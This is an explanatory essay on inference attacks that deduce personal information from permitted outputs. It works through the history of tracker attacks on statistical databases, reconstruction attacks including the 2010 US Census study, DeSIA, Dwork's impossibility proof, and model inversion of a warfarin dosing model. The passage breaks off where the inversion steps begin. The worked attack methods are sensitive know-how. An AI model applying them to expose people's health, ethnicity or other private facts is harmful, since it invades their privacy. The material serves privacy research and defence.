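# Inference attacks on securely stored data: why confidentiality, integrity and availability do not guarantee privacy

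## What do standard security controls promise, and what does privacy require?

In an inference attack, someone works out personal information from data or outputs they can already see, without reading the protected record itself. The data or outputs can be published totals, a medical model's predictions, the list of numbers a face recognition system uses to identify a face, or the traffic at an encrypted database. *Security and Privacy*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning in software, describes how a model can predict from purchase records that a customer is pregnant, though the customer has not disclosed it and in some cases does not yet know. The shop's own software makes this prediction in its intended use, without a break-in, so even the best available protection for the purchase records would not prevent it.

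Data security and data privacy are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *A Survey of Data Security* (Roy, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) follows IBM in defining data security as the protection of digital information from unauthorised access, corruption or theft throughout its life. For privacy, it draws on a broader definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes freedom from intrusion into a person's private life through "undue or illegal gathering and use of data". Roy and colleagues write that encryption and access rules can keep private data as secret as any other data, but "there is more to achieving privacy than secrecy".

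### Three goals and two controls

Security engineers usually describe a secure system by three goals, called the CIA triad. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties see the data. Integrity means that nobody changes or destroys the data improperly, and that the owner can detect it if somebody does. Availability means that people entitled to the data can reach it when they need it. The textbook chapter applies all three to a photo-sharing site. Only people the user has chosen should be able to read a private post (confidentiality), only the user and authorised moderators should be able to alter or delete it (integrity), and a prankster who uploads thousands of images should not be able to overload the service that screens pictures for violence (availability).

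An inference attack can succeed without altering records or slowing servers, so it need not affect integrity or availability. An attacker who works by sending queries even needs the system to be available to answer them. The argument is therefore about confidentiality and the two controls that organisations mostly rely on to provide it.

Encryption at rest means storing data in scrambled form, so that someone who takes the disk or file without the key cannot read it. Symmetric-key encryption, the usual choice for large amounts of data, uses the same secret key *k* to encrypt and decrypt. A function *e* turns readable text *p* into ciphertext, *c* = *e*(*k*, *p*), and a function *d* turns it back, *p* = *d*(*k*, *c*). This protection lasts only until the data is decrypted, which happens constantly in ordinary use because most software has to read data to search, sort or display it.

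Radack's (2007) NIST bulletin, *Using Storage Encryption Technologies to Protect End User Devices*, describes when encryption stops protecting the data on a laptop. Full disk encryption makes the whole drive, including the operating system, unreadable while the computer is off, and the user must authenticate to start it. Once the computer has started, only the operating system guards the files. Full disk encryption therefore protects the data if someone steals a switched-off laptop, but it decrypts the data in every authorised session, whatever the user intends. Encrypting individual files or folders protects them for longer, until the user authenticates for those files in particular, but it leaves file names and other descriptive details readable. Radack gives the example of an organisation that names files by Social Security number, where an intruder can learn who has a file without decrypting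 one.

Databases follow the same pattern. Microsoft's *Transparent data encryption (TDE)* describes a feature that encrypts a database's files on disk to protect against someone who steals drives or backup tapes, attaches the database to another machine and browses it. According to ITPro Today's *Transparent Data Encryption FAQs*, the feature does not keep the data from database administrators or other authorised users, so an organisation that wants to shut out its own administrators has to encrypt selected data in the application.

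A stricter arrangement keeps the key away from the machine that stores the data. In *Encryption scenarios*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, a financial services company encrypts its customer data before uploading it to a cloud provider and manages the keys itself. The provider stores only ciphertext, so neither the provider nor an attacker who compromises its systems can decrypt the data. Authorised staff at the company can still read everything, and the provider can still see encrypted records being uploaded and retrieved.

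Access control is the set of rules a system enforces on which users or programs may read or change which data. Each time a subject (a user or program) asks to perform an operation (read, write, delete) on an object (a file, a table, a row), the system checks a policy and allows or refuses the request. Roy and colleagues describe several ways to set the policy. Under discretionary access control, a person with access to a file may pass that access on. Under mandatory access control, a central policy fixes who may open what, and users cannot loosen it. Role-based access control emerged because people outside the military were dissatisfied with both.

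One of these schemes, the Bell–LaPadula model, does try to control what happens after a permitted read. It formalises the American military's levels of secrecy, and it stops people from opening files above their clearance or writing to files at a lower level, so that secret material cannot pass to lower levels. But even the second rule works on labelled files. A fact that someone deduces from three permitted figures has no label and no entry in any access list, so the system has no way to refuse it. Access control can usefully reduce the number of people able to make the deduction, but it cannot detect which readers are making it.

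### Harm from authorised processing

In January 2017, NIST published *An Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management in Federal Systems* (Brooks, Garcia and colleagues, 2017) as internal report NISTIR 8062. It was written for US agencies, which had extensive guidance on security risk but no agreed way to assess privacy risk. The report provided terms for this gap by separating two models of how problems arise. In the security model, someone does something unauthorised, and information or a system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. In what the report calls the byproduct model, the operator plans and permits the processing of personal information, but the processing still leads to problems for individuals.

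Their main example is the smart electricity meter, which records a household's consumption in fine detail. These readings can show when people are at home and which appliances they are running. Some communities resisted the meters, and Brooks and colleagues say this was largely because the readings reveal behaviour inside the home, and much less because residents doubted that utilities could keep them secure. Their evidence is press coverage and a law review article, so the example is a fair illustration but not a measure of public opinion. The argument doesn't depend on public opinion, though, because even if a utility encrypted every reading and never suffered a breach, people with authorised access could still see when a family goes on holiday.

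A conventional risk assessment would probably miss this. Lefkovitz, Nadeau and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Building the Bridge Between Privacy and Cybersecurity for Federal Systems*, a bulletin that accompanied the report. Security assessors look for threats that could exploit vulnerabilities, but a meter that collects readings is an authorised part of the system working as intended. They expect that stretching the word "threat" to cover it would cause more confusion than clarity, so they use "problematic data action" for an operation on personal information that could adversely affect individuals. The assessor then estimates how likely an operation is to become a problem for a typical person, and how bad the problem would be.

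Some security measures can themselves create privacy problems. Software that monitors staff activity round the clock to detect intruders can also reveal a lot about the staff that is unrelated to intruders. Conversely, a leaked trade secret is a security failure that need not affect anyone's privacy. Brooks and colleagues also list questions that existing security guidance does not address: what personal information an agency collects, what results from a poor consent mechanism, and which new uses of the data by authorised people are acceptable. They conclude that an agency cannot manage privacy effectively by managing security alone.

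NISTIR 8062 adds three privacy objectives to the three security goals. Lefkovitz and colleagues define these objectives, and the meter example shows what each would require in practice.

Predictability means "enabling reliable assumptions by individuals, owners, and operators" about personal information and its processing. A householder who assumes that the meter is for billing should not later discover that someone has been studying when the family sleeps. Brooks and colleagues want people not to be surprised, but do not require everyone to understand the technical details. They suggest testing whether customers have read and understood a privacy notice, whereas a compliance check would only confirm that the notice exists.

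Manageability is the capability for "granular administration" of personal information, including alteration, deletion and selective disclosure. A utility with a manageable system could correct a wrong reading, delete last year's half-hourly figures, and give the billing department a monthly total without the detailed readings. Individuals need not hold the controls themselves. In a fraud detection system, for example, it would be unwise to let them edit their own entries.

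Disassociability means processing personal information or events without linking them to individuals or devices "beyond the operational requirements of the system". For example, an engineer balancing the load on a street needs the street's total but not the households' names. This is the objective that bears most directly on inference. Brooks and colleagues distinguish it from confidentiality, which is about preventing unauthorised access, because exposure can do harm "even within an authorized perimeter". They accept that some services, such as direct health care, may have to identify the person, but say an agency should not call the link a requirement merely because removing it would be difficult. The agency may knowingly accept the risk of keeping the link, but it should then record it as a risk.

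NIST's distinction between security and privacy fits inference attacks well but imperfectly. *Making Privacy Concrete (Three Words Not Usually Found Together)*, a NIST blog post by four of the report's contributors, distinguishes security, which deals with unauthorised behaviour in a system, from privacy, which deals with permissible processing. The two overlap where personal information needs securing. The permissible processing here is the operator's own, but an inference attack often combines it with an outsider's unwelcome purpose. A person who sends only permitted queries in order to expose a neighbour does not fit neatly into either category. The terms of use may forbid this, but the software can only check whether the queries are permitted, not why they were sent.

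### What a trained model gives out

Many systems vulnerable to inference attacks use machine learning. A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. In supervised learning, the most common kind, developers supply examples with the right answers, such as chest X-rays with their diagnoses. A training algorithm then adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, to minimise the model's errors on those examples. Once deployed, the model outputs a prediction for each new case, often with a confidence score, such as pneumonia with 93% confidence.

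The finished model does not normally store the X-rays as image files, but training on them shaped its parameters. Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, point out that the parameters of any useful model, and therefore its predictions, must contain some information about the training data. Most of this information is general, such as what pneumonia looks like on film, and the model is trained to learn it. Strobel and Shokri count as a privacy violation only what an observer learns about one person's record beyond such general patterns.

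An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from an input so that similar inputs get similar lists. For example, two photographs of the same person should produce more similar lists than photographs of two different people. A face recognition system stores such a list, called a face template, for each person it has to recognise. People can't make sense of a template by reading it, but a program may still be able to recover information from it.

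Attackers usually have auxiliary information, which is anything they already know from other sources, such as a target's age, published statistics or the hours at which a neighbour's car leaves the drive. This information can make an otherwise harmless output revealing. For example, flat electricity readings over a long weekend don't identify anyone unless an attacker can link them to an address.

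The last two terms, black-box and white-box, describe how much of the model the attacker can reach. A black-box attacker can only submit queries and see the outputs. A white-box attacker also has the model's internals, most importantly its parameters. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call black-box attacks the most practical, because they use interfaces that are already available for normal use. A customer of a cloud service that sells predictions, for example, has all the access such an attack requires. Between the two are gray-box cases, such as an attacker who knows how a model is built but lacks its parameters. The NIST definition of white-box also gives the attacker the training data. That makes sense for attacks meant to fool a model, but an attacker who already has the training data has no need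 to infer it. For privacy attacks, the useful definition is Strobel and Shokri's, which gives the attacker complete access to the parameters but none to the training data.

### Is inference simply a confidentiality failure?

One reasonable objection is that this argument defines confidentiality too narrowly. NIST's online glossary entry for *confidentiality* opens with wording from US federal law that defines it as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, "including means for protecting personal privacy and proprietary information". Under this definition, a system that lets a stranger deduce a patient's diagnosis has failed at confidentiality, and inference attacks are security failures like any other. The same page also lists much narrower definitions from other NIST publications, including one that covers only the ability to protect data "so that unauthorized parties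 cannot view the data". By that definition, confidentiality has not failed, because the stranger never viewed the patient's record.

Some official bodies have classified inference attacks as confidentiality violations. In *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST draft, Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) wrote that a confidentiality violation occurs when an adversary "extracts or infers usable information about the model and data". They included two inference attacks: model inversion, which uses a model to reconstruct inputs like those in its private training data, and membership inference, which determines whether a given person's record was in the training data. They treated privacy violations as a special class of confidentiality violation. Strobel and Shokri cite this draft and a 2020 ICO consultation document as official recognition that membership inference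 violates confidentiality.

NIST has since changed the label. It withdrew the draft on 8 March 2023 and replaced it with the taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues updated in 2025. For attacks on predictive models, the new document lists availability breakdown, integrity violation and "privacy compromise", where a security engineer would expect the third category to be confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers in the field tend to use "privacy" to cover both attacks on the secrecy of the model itself and outputs that expose the training data. But they still present all three categories as types of security violation, so the taxonomy does not place inference outside security.

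The broad reading of confidentiality, which counts inference as a violation, is reasonable. It may also state the goal better, because a patient whose diagnosis gets out has little reason to care whether somebody opened the file or deduced its contents. But adopting this reading doesn't make the controls protect against more. Tabassi and colleagues, who adopt it, list data encryption and other traditional access control measures only as defences against people who get at the training data. They list other techniques for attacks on a finished model, including differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a set factor.

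Strobel and Shokri apply the same division to attacks. Direct leakage happens when an untrusted party can reach the data. Access control prevents this, as does confidential computing, a family of methods that keep data hidden from the computer's operator during processing. Indirect leakage happens when someone who sees only the model infers information about the data, and they state that these measures cannot prevent it. Vassilev and colleagues agree that a model may still be open to privacy attacks even if its developer keeps the data hidden throughout training.

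Tabassi and colleagues list homomorphic encryption, which lets a program compute on data without decrypting them, among the defences for a finished model, whereas Strobel and Shokri group it with the measures that stop only direct leakage. The classifications differ because they concern different data. Homomorphic encryption hides the scan that a patient submits to a diagnostic model, but it does not stop someone who reads the decrypted prediction from using it to draw inferences about the people whose scans trained the model.

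A database with flawless encryption at rest and flawless access control can therefore still lack confidentiality in the broad sense. Under the narrow reading, the same database has confidentiality but lacks privacy. The two readings differ only in terminology, but an organization makes a mistake if it mixes them. It does this when it shows an auditor its encryption certificate and access rules, which are evidence of confidentiality in the narrow sense, and then claims to protect "personal privacy", which belongs to the broad sense.

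### Where the attacker stands

Whether an inference attack involves a breach depends on how the attacker obtained the material. In the table, a "security rule" means a rule that the system enforces, such as a password check or a read permission. A clause in the terms of use does not count.

| Attacker's position | What the attacker has | Has anyone broken a security rule before the inference begins? |
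|---|---|---|
| Permitted user of queries | Counts, averages or other statistics from a database whose individual records stay closed to this user | No |
| Permitted user of a model | Predictions, perhaps with confidence scores (black-box); sometimes the parameters too (white-box) | No, if the owner offers the model as a service or publishes its parameters. Yes, if someone stole the parameters |
| Lawful reader of text | Posts, messages or documents that the reader may read | No |
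| Holder of a leaked face template | A stored list of numbers, without the photograph behind it | Yes: someone copied the template out of the system. A company that runs the system holds templates without any breach |
| Observer of an encrypted server | Ciphertexts, and the pattern of which encrypted records each search returns | No, if the observer is the provider that runs the server. Yes, if an outsider broke in to watch |

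In the plain "no" cases, every security control has worked, and the access log shows only permitted requests from a permitted account.

The template thief and the intruder on the encrypted server are different because each needs a partial breach first, which better security could have prevented. Their attacks therefore don't prove that sound security fails to protect privacy, but inference can increase the loss once a breach has happened. A company that loses a file of face templates may truthfully tell its customers that the file contained no photographs, and a cloud provider may truthfully report after a break-in that the intruder obtained only ciphertext. Customers would still need to know what the attacker could infer from the stolen data.

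## How can permitted queries reveal a record nobody was allowed to see?

Many organisations let staff query a database about groups of people but not about individuals. A hospital might let its planners see counts and totals from the personnel database but not any employee's record. Computer scientists call a database restricted in this way a statistical database. A query about a group of one would reveal information about that person, so designers usually set a minimum group size. Suppose the hospital's system refuses any query about fewer than five people.

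A planner wants to know how many sick days a colleague took last year. He knows that she works in cardiology and was born in 1971. The system refuses a query about women in cardiology born in 1971, because she is the only one. He therefore asks for the total sick days of all eight women in cardiology, and the answer is 61. Then he asks for the total of the seven who were not born in 1971, and the answer is 40. His colleague took 61 − 40 = 21 sick days.

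Both queries cover more than five people, so the system answers them.

### The tracker attack

Jan Schlörer, a researcher at the University of Ulm, worked out this attack for counts in the 1970s. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, extended it to totals and other statistics. Let *A* stand for "woman in cardiology" and *B* for "born in 1971". The target is the only person who fits both descriptions, *A* and *B*. The group that fits *A* but not *B* is called her individual tracker, *T*, because it helps the questioner to track her down. If *q* is the answer to a query for a count or a total, then

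*q*(*A* and *B*) = *q*(*A*) − *q*(*T*).

The planner can use the same formula to check that exactly one person fits his description. He asks how many people are in each group and gets 8 and 7. If the difference were two, the subtraction would give him the combined sick days of two women. The attack therefore depends on auxiliary information that singles out one person, not on the groups being large. If cardiology had only three women, he could add all the hospital's porters to both queries, and the porters would cancel out in the subtraction.

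A minimum group size also needs a matching maximum. Otherwise the planner could ask about all the staff, then about all the staff except his colleague, and subtract one answer from the other. Denning and colleagues therefore studied a stricter rule, under which a database of *n* people answers only queries about groups of at least *k* and at most *n* − *k* members. If the hospital has 200 employees and *k* is 5, the permitted groups have 5 to 195 people, which still allows both of the planner's earlier queries.

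Each target requires a new individual tracker, but Denning and colleagues found a general tracker that works for everyone in the database. It can be any group with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members, which in this hospital means 10 to 190 people, so the planner can use the 90 men. Suppose that the men took 600 sick days and the 110 women took 800, for a total of 1,400. The planner asks for the total for everyone who is either a man or a woman in cardiology born in 1971, and gets 621. He then asks for the total for everyone who is either a woman or a woman in cardiology born in 1971, and gets 800, since his colleague is already among the women. Together the two answers count every employee once and his colleague twice, so she took 621 + 800 − 1,400 = 21 sick days. Starting with the same totals for men and women, he can calculate the answer to any query that the system refuses for being too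 small, and a variant of the formula handles those that are too large.

Raising the minimum, *k*, does not solve the problem. General trackers can exist until *k* exceeds a quarter of the database. To rule them out, the hospital would have to refuse every question about fewer than 51 or more than 149 of its 200 employees, and its planners could no longer ask about cardiology. Even then, Denning and colleagues show that a pair of overlapping groups, which they call a double tracker, can serve the same purpose until *k* exceeds a third of the database. Individual trackers usually exist beyond that point, so even limits strict enough to ruin the database for statistics would not secure the records.

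Trackers also seem easy to find. A general tracker exists if the database holds at least 4*k* people and they fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes. In a medical database that Schlörer examined, ten or fewer characteristics were enough to identify 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. Someone who knew ten characteristics of a patient could find an individual tracker, if there was one, within 2¹⁰ = 1,024 queries. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had definitively studied the search for trackers in real databases, but trackers become more likely as the people in a database become more varied, and a database needs that variety to be worth querying.

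### Why the system doesn't notice

Access control checks each request separately, and each of the planner's requests is harmless by itself. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, considered whether more advanced mechanisms would help, including ones that track where information came from as it moves between files. They concluded that these mechanisms were unsuitable because they neither interpret the database's contents nor keep a history of the information already released. Denning and Denning, in *Data Security*, accordingly list inference controls as a separate kind of safeguard from access controls.

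An obvious remedy is to keep a history of past queries. Denning and Schlörer (1983), in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, review two ways to use it. The first is to refuse any query whose group shares more than a few members with an earlier group. This stops trackers, but after answering one query about the whole staff, the system would have to refuse almost every later query, because any group with more than a few members overlaps too much with the whole staff. Denning and Schlörer consider this method of no practical interest.

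The other method, the audit expert, is more selective. It keeps a table with a column for each person and rows representing the totals that a user could calculate from the answers so far. The planner's first query would add a row with a 1 for each of the eight women, and his second would add a row with a 1 for seven of them. Subtracting one row from the other leaves a single 1, in his colleague's column, so the system would refuse the second query. The work needed for each new query grows with the square of the number of people, which Denning and Schlörer thought might be practical for small databases. But the method protects only against exact disclosure of one person's value. It does not stop a planner from learning that his colleague took between 20 and 22 days, or from learning the combined total of two people. If the system keeps a separate history for each account, two planners can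 also get around the check by dividing the queries between them.

Denning and Schlörer conclude that minimum group sizes can be valuable in combination with other techniques but are "easily subverted when used alone". They suggest adding techniques such as rounding the answers or adding random noise to them. If the planner's two totals could each be wrong by up to five days, his subtraction would give a figure anywhere between 11 and 31. Repeating the queries wouldn't improve his estimate, provided that the system always gave the same wrong answer to the same question. It was reasonable to hope that errors too small to matter to a statistician would hide each individual.

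### How much error is enough?

In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim (2003) proved that a system that answers many queries must add large errors to preserve privacy. In their model, each of *n* people has one secret bit, a 0 or a 1, such as whether the person has a certain disease. An attacker can name any subset of the people and ask how many of them have a 1. The system may use any rule to choose its answer, as long as the answer is within *E* of the true count.

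They considered two attackers. One has unlimited time and asks about every possible subset, which takes 2ⁿ queries, then searches for any list of bits that fits all the answers to within *E*. Every such list agrees with the real database on all but at most 4*E* people. To see why, suppose a candidate list is wrong about more than 4*E* people. Then it must have either more than 2*E* false 0s or more than 2*E* false 1s. For the query about exactly the people with that error, the candidate's count differs from the true count by more than 2*E*, so no answer can be within *E* of both. The attacker has asked that query, so the candidate has already been eliminated. The attacker therefore recovers nearly the whole database unless the error is a substantial fraction of *n*.

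Nobody could ask 2ⁿ queries of a real database, so their second result matters more. The attacker asks about roughly *n*(log *n*)² randomly chosen subsets and uses linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many constraints at once. The calculation takes polynomial time, so it remains feasible as the database grows. If *E* grows more slowly than the square root of *n*, then for any fixed fraction, however small, the attacker recovers all but that fraction of the bits in a large enough database, with a negligible probability of failure.

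Thousands of wrong answers can reveal the right records because each answer still rules out many possible databases. Suppose there are 10,000 patients, each answer is off by up to 5 in either direction, and a candidate list is wrong about 1,000 of the patients. A random query includes about half of those 1,000. Even if the candidate's false 1s and false 0s balance overall, they will rarely balance exactly within a random subset, and the candidate's count will typically be off by about 16. Whenever it is off by more than 10, the system's answer cannot be within 5 of both the true count and the candidate's count, so the candidate is eliminated. This happens in about half of all random queries. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, but if each query eliminates about half of the seriously wrong ones, 12,000 queries will almost certainly eliminate them all. The real database is never eliminated, because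 its counts are always within 5 of the answers.

The square root of *n* arises because the imbalance in a random subset is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of people the candidate gets wrong. Errors must be at least about that large to hide it. For 10,000 patients the square root is 100, so a system that answers this many queries needs errors on the order of 100 patients, which would overwhelm any statistic about a single ward.

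The result depends on the number of queries as well as the error. Dwork and Nissim (2004), in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, summarise it as saying that substantial noise is unavoidable unless the number of queries is sub-linear in the size of the database, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of people. They thought this limit was becoming realistic as databases grew. The model also gives the attacker more freedom than a real query system usually would, because the attacker can pick any subset of named people, while real systems usually accept only descriptions such as "women in cardiology". Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, accepts that the theory is relevant but objects that it doesn't mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed, because many different databases may fit the same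 published statistics. Whether they do in a particular case has to be measured.

### Reconstructing the 2010 US Census

The US Census Bureau measured how much its own published statistics reveal about individual records. For the 2010 census, it published more than 150 billion statistics about 308,745,538 people. Many of these statistics described individual census blocks, which can have a single resident. To protect confidentiality, the Bureau swapped some household records between places before publishing totals. It assumed that totals needed less protection than records, and it considered even the swapped records too revealing to release. When it published microdata, which are individual records without names, it released only a 10% sample and gave no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people.

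Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* by trying to reconstruct individual records from the totals. They used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age, race and Hispanic ethnicity. The figures here come from the version the *Harvard Data Science Review* accepted.

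A block in South Dakota with one resident is a simple example. One table shows that the resident is white, another that the only white resident is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. No single table contains all of this, but anyone can combine the three by hand. For larger blocks, Abowd and colleagues wrote an equation for each published total, requiring the numbers of people of each possible type to add up to it. They then used a commercial solver to find whole numbers that satisfied all the equations.

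Two of the tables together give the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age bands in every block. Any reconstruction that fits the tables therefore has the right sexes and age bands, and only race and ethnicity remain uncertain. Abowd and colleagues measured this uncertainty by calculating, for each block, the largest share of records that could differ between any two such reconstructions. For 70% of the inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, this share was zero, which means that only one set of records fits the tables, and an attacker can prove this from public data alone. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the records could differ.

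This answers one of the main criticisms of the Bureau's earlier results. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) argued that the Bureau had reported just one of a practically infinite number of possible reconstructions, each assigning different identities. His argument is a good reason to measure how much the reconstructions vary. But even a very large number of solutions can be nearly identical, and 70% of blocks have only one solution once age is put into bands. The calculation also shows how extra tables help an attacker. With 32 of the 34 tables, 83 million people lived in blocks with a single solution, and adding the other two tables raised that number by 14 million.

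Reconstructed records have no names. To attach names, Abowd and colleagues simulated an attacker who has a list of names, addresses, sexes and dates of birth, and who looks for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age as someone on the list. The attacker then infers that person's race and ethnicity from the matching record. The team ran the attack with two lists, the first of which combined files bought from four commercial data companies around 2010. It was fairly inaccurate, and only 37% of its usable records agreed with the census on the person's block, sex and age band. The second list came from the confidential census responses, with race and ethnicity removed, to simulate an attacker with excellent information. The team checked the inferred race and ethnicity against the original responses, before any swapping.

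With the commercial list, the attack produced 166 million matches, of which 68 million were correct. With the accurate list, it produced 268 million, of which 209 million were correct.

### Was the Census attack better than guessing?

These totals don't show how many matches an attacker could have got by guessing. Americans often live near people of the same race, so someone who guesses that each person belongs to the largest racial group in their block will often be right. Francis (2022) made these guesses in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, using an idea from earlier critics of the Bureau. He called this a "non-attack" because the Bureau publishes block statistics partly so that people can learn which group is in the majority.

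Abowd and colleagues confirm that this criticism is correct for the population as a whole. They compared the reconstruction with two ways of guessing. The majority guess assigns everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block. The proportional guess picks at random according to each group's share of the block, so it guesses "Asian" one time in ten if 10% of residents are Asian. The table shows how often each method was right about the people it matched.

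| People considered | Attacker's list | Reconstruction | Majority guess | Proportional guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Commercial | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone | Accurate | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Most exposed group | Commercial | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Most exposed group | Accurate | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

Across the whole population, the reconstruction attack did slightly worse with the commercial list than simply guessing that each person matched the majority in their block, and barely better with the accurate list. The national totals are therefore poor evidence of a leak. The Bureau's reply rests on the most exposed people, who differ from the majority in their block, are each the only person there of their sex and age band, and live in a block with only one possible reconstruction. For this group, the attack was right about 19 times in 20. If such a person had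 not answered the census, the block's tables would contain no record of that sex and age band for the attacker to match, so the inference must come from the person's own response.

I's easy to overstate this result, however.

The exposed group is about 3.4 million people, but the 95% applies only to the 2.4 million for whom the attacker with the accurate list found a match. For most of the rest, swapping had removed the matching record from the block, so it did protect some people. The commercial figure covers only people whose block was right in the purchased data, and a real buyer could not have known who they were. The majority guess is bound to do badly on people selected for differing from the majority, so the proportional guess is the fairer comparison. The attack was still right more than four times as often as the proportional guess. The reconstructed records were almost as revealing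 as the swapped file that the Bureau had refused to publish.

Abowd and colleagues chose race and ethnicity as an illustration, and suggest that people would worry more about an attack that revealed a same-sex marriage or an adopted child. Such an attack is a plausible extension of theirs, but they did not attempt to reconstruct households. For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced its old method with one based on differential privacy.

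### Would publishing fewer statistics help?

The census attack had access to billions of statistics, and Dinur and Nissim's efficient attacker needs more queries than there are people. *DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) tests whether an organisation is safe if it accepts no queries and publishes only a short, fixed list of totals, with fewer totals than people in the database.

Their attack is an attribute inference attack, which aims to infer one unknown fact about one known person and does not require recovering the whole database. The attacker knows all the target's other attributes and that nobody else in the database shares the same combination. The attacker also knows the size of the database and has a similar dataset to learn from.

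DeSIA first checks whether the reported totals leave only one possible value for the fact the attacker wants to learn. Suppose a hospital reports that nine of the staff on a ward smoke and that eight of the ward's nurses smoke, and the attacker knows that the only staff member who isn't a nurse is a porter. The program finds a set of records that fits these totals, in which the porter smokes. It then adds the condition that he does not smoke and searches again. No set of records fits, so he must be a smoker. If both values remain possible, a second part of the program estimates how likely each one is.

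Mao and colleagues tried this using a US Census Bureau microdata file as the secret database. Before calculating the totals, they replaced everyone's sensitive value with a random one, so the attacker could not infer it from a person's other attributes, such as age or race. Any success beyond chance had to come from the published totals. DeSIA correctly flagged 14% of the people who had the value in question, at a setting where it wrongly flagged one in a thousand of those who did not.

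Most people could not be confidently identified, but a minority could, and an average over the whole database would hide them. DeSIA also did much better than reconstruction attacks like the Census Bureau's. The team adapted those attacks by generating many possible databases and taking a majority vote on the target's value. DeSIA still performed well when they varied the number of statistics and the amount of added noise. It assumes the attacker knows a lot, though a colleague, relative or employer may know nearly enough about one person. Mao and colleagues conclude that aggregation alone is not enough to protect privacy, even with relatively few totals, and that organisations should test their statistics before releasing them.

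### Can any useful release teach an attacker nothing?

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a very demanding goal for statistical databases, that access to the database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Good encryption meets a similar standard, since an eavesdropper learns essentially nothing about the message from the ciphertext. But encryption relies on the intended reader having a key that the eavesdropper lacks, whereas an attacker can read published statistics like anyone else.

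In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Cynthia Dwork proved that no useful release can meet Dalenius's goal against every possible attacker. Suppose, for example, that exact height is sensitive, and that a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. An attacker has heard that the American radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The attacker learns little about her height from this alone. But if the database gives the Lithuanian average as 5 feet 6 inches, the attacker can work out that she is 5 feet 4. The attacker has used the database to learn her height, even though she isn't Lithuanian and her record need not be in it.

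The general proof turns this example into a recipe that works for any useful release. It starts from four premises:

1. The release is useful. People who see it learn the answers to some questions about the data, and they could not have predicted those answers beforehand.
2. There is some fact about a person whose disclosure would count as a privacy breach. Even someone who knew this fact would remain sufficiently uncertain about the useful answers.
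3. The release rarely exposes the fact by itself. If it did, it would already have failed.
4. The attacker may have any auxiliary information at all, including information that depends on the contents of the database.

Suppose the attacker's auxiliary information is a ciphertext of the sensitive fact, encrypted with a key derived from the useful answers. The attacker can't predict those answers, so they can't decrypt the fact until the release reveals the answers and lets them derive the key. They learn the fact only because of the release, which is what Dalenius wanted to rule out. In the height example, "two inches shorter" is the ciphertext and the Lithuanian average is the key.

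The argument still applies when noise is added to the release. Dwork extended the proof to releases whose answers are only approximately correct, using a technique that derives the same key from slightly different inputs. A release so inaccurate that nobody learned anything from it would avoid the problem, but it would not be useful.

The premise about auxiliary information is the most open to objection, because real attackers seldom receive a hint constructed to fit next month's statistics. The proof shows that a publisher cannot promise to prevent all privacy harm from its statistics without knowing what every reader already knows, but it does not show that every published average endangers somebody, or how often such harm occurs. Later work therefore mostly adopts a narrower goal. Abowd and colleagues, citing a 2010 paper by Dwork and Moni Naor, say that a statistical agency should prevent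 only the inferences that an attacker could not have made if the person's record had been left out. Under that standard, an agency may publish the average height of Lithuanian women, but the hospital should not have answered the queries about sick days, because the planner could not have calculated 21 without his colleague's record.

Dwork's proof applies only when somebody receives useful answers, since a system that refused every query would meet Dalenius's goal. The proof does not show that access control is defective, because it involves no forged password or unauthorized read.

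## How can a trained model reveal a hidden fact about a person?

A published prediction model can expose individuals to attribute inference, just as published averages and totals can. Medical researchers often restrict access to their patient records but print the model they built from them in a journal so that doctors elsewhere can use it. Someone who already knows a few facts about a patient may be able to work out another from the model.

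### Running a dosing model backwards

In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied models that recommend a dose of warfarin, a drug that helps prevent strokes by making blood less likely to clot. The right dose can be ten times as high for one patient as for another. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Doctors therefore usually start with a standard dose and adjust it over weeks or months until they find the patient's stable dose.

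Genes account for part of the difference in dose between patients. At one position in a gene called VKORC1, a person inherits one of two letters, G or A, from each parent, so the possible genotypes are G/G, A/G and A/A. A second gene, CYP2C9, also affects the dose. An international consortium collected genotypes, medical details and stable doses from 21 sites in nine countries and used them to build a linear regression model, which predicts the dose by multiplying each fact about a patient by a fixed weight and adding up the results.

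A doctor enters the genotype and gets a dose. The attacker knows the dose and wants the genotype. Fredrikson and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the target's stable dose and some basic facts such as age, race, height and weight. The attacker can also query the model, and knows how common each genotype is among the patients and how large the model's errors usually are. Researchers commonly publish both of these figures. The patient records themselves stay closed to the attacker, who proceeds as follows:

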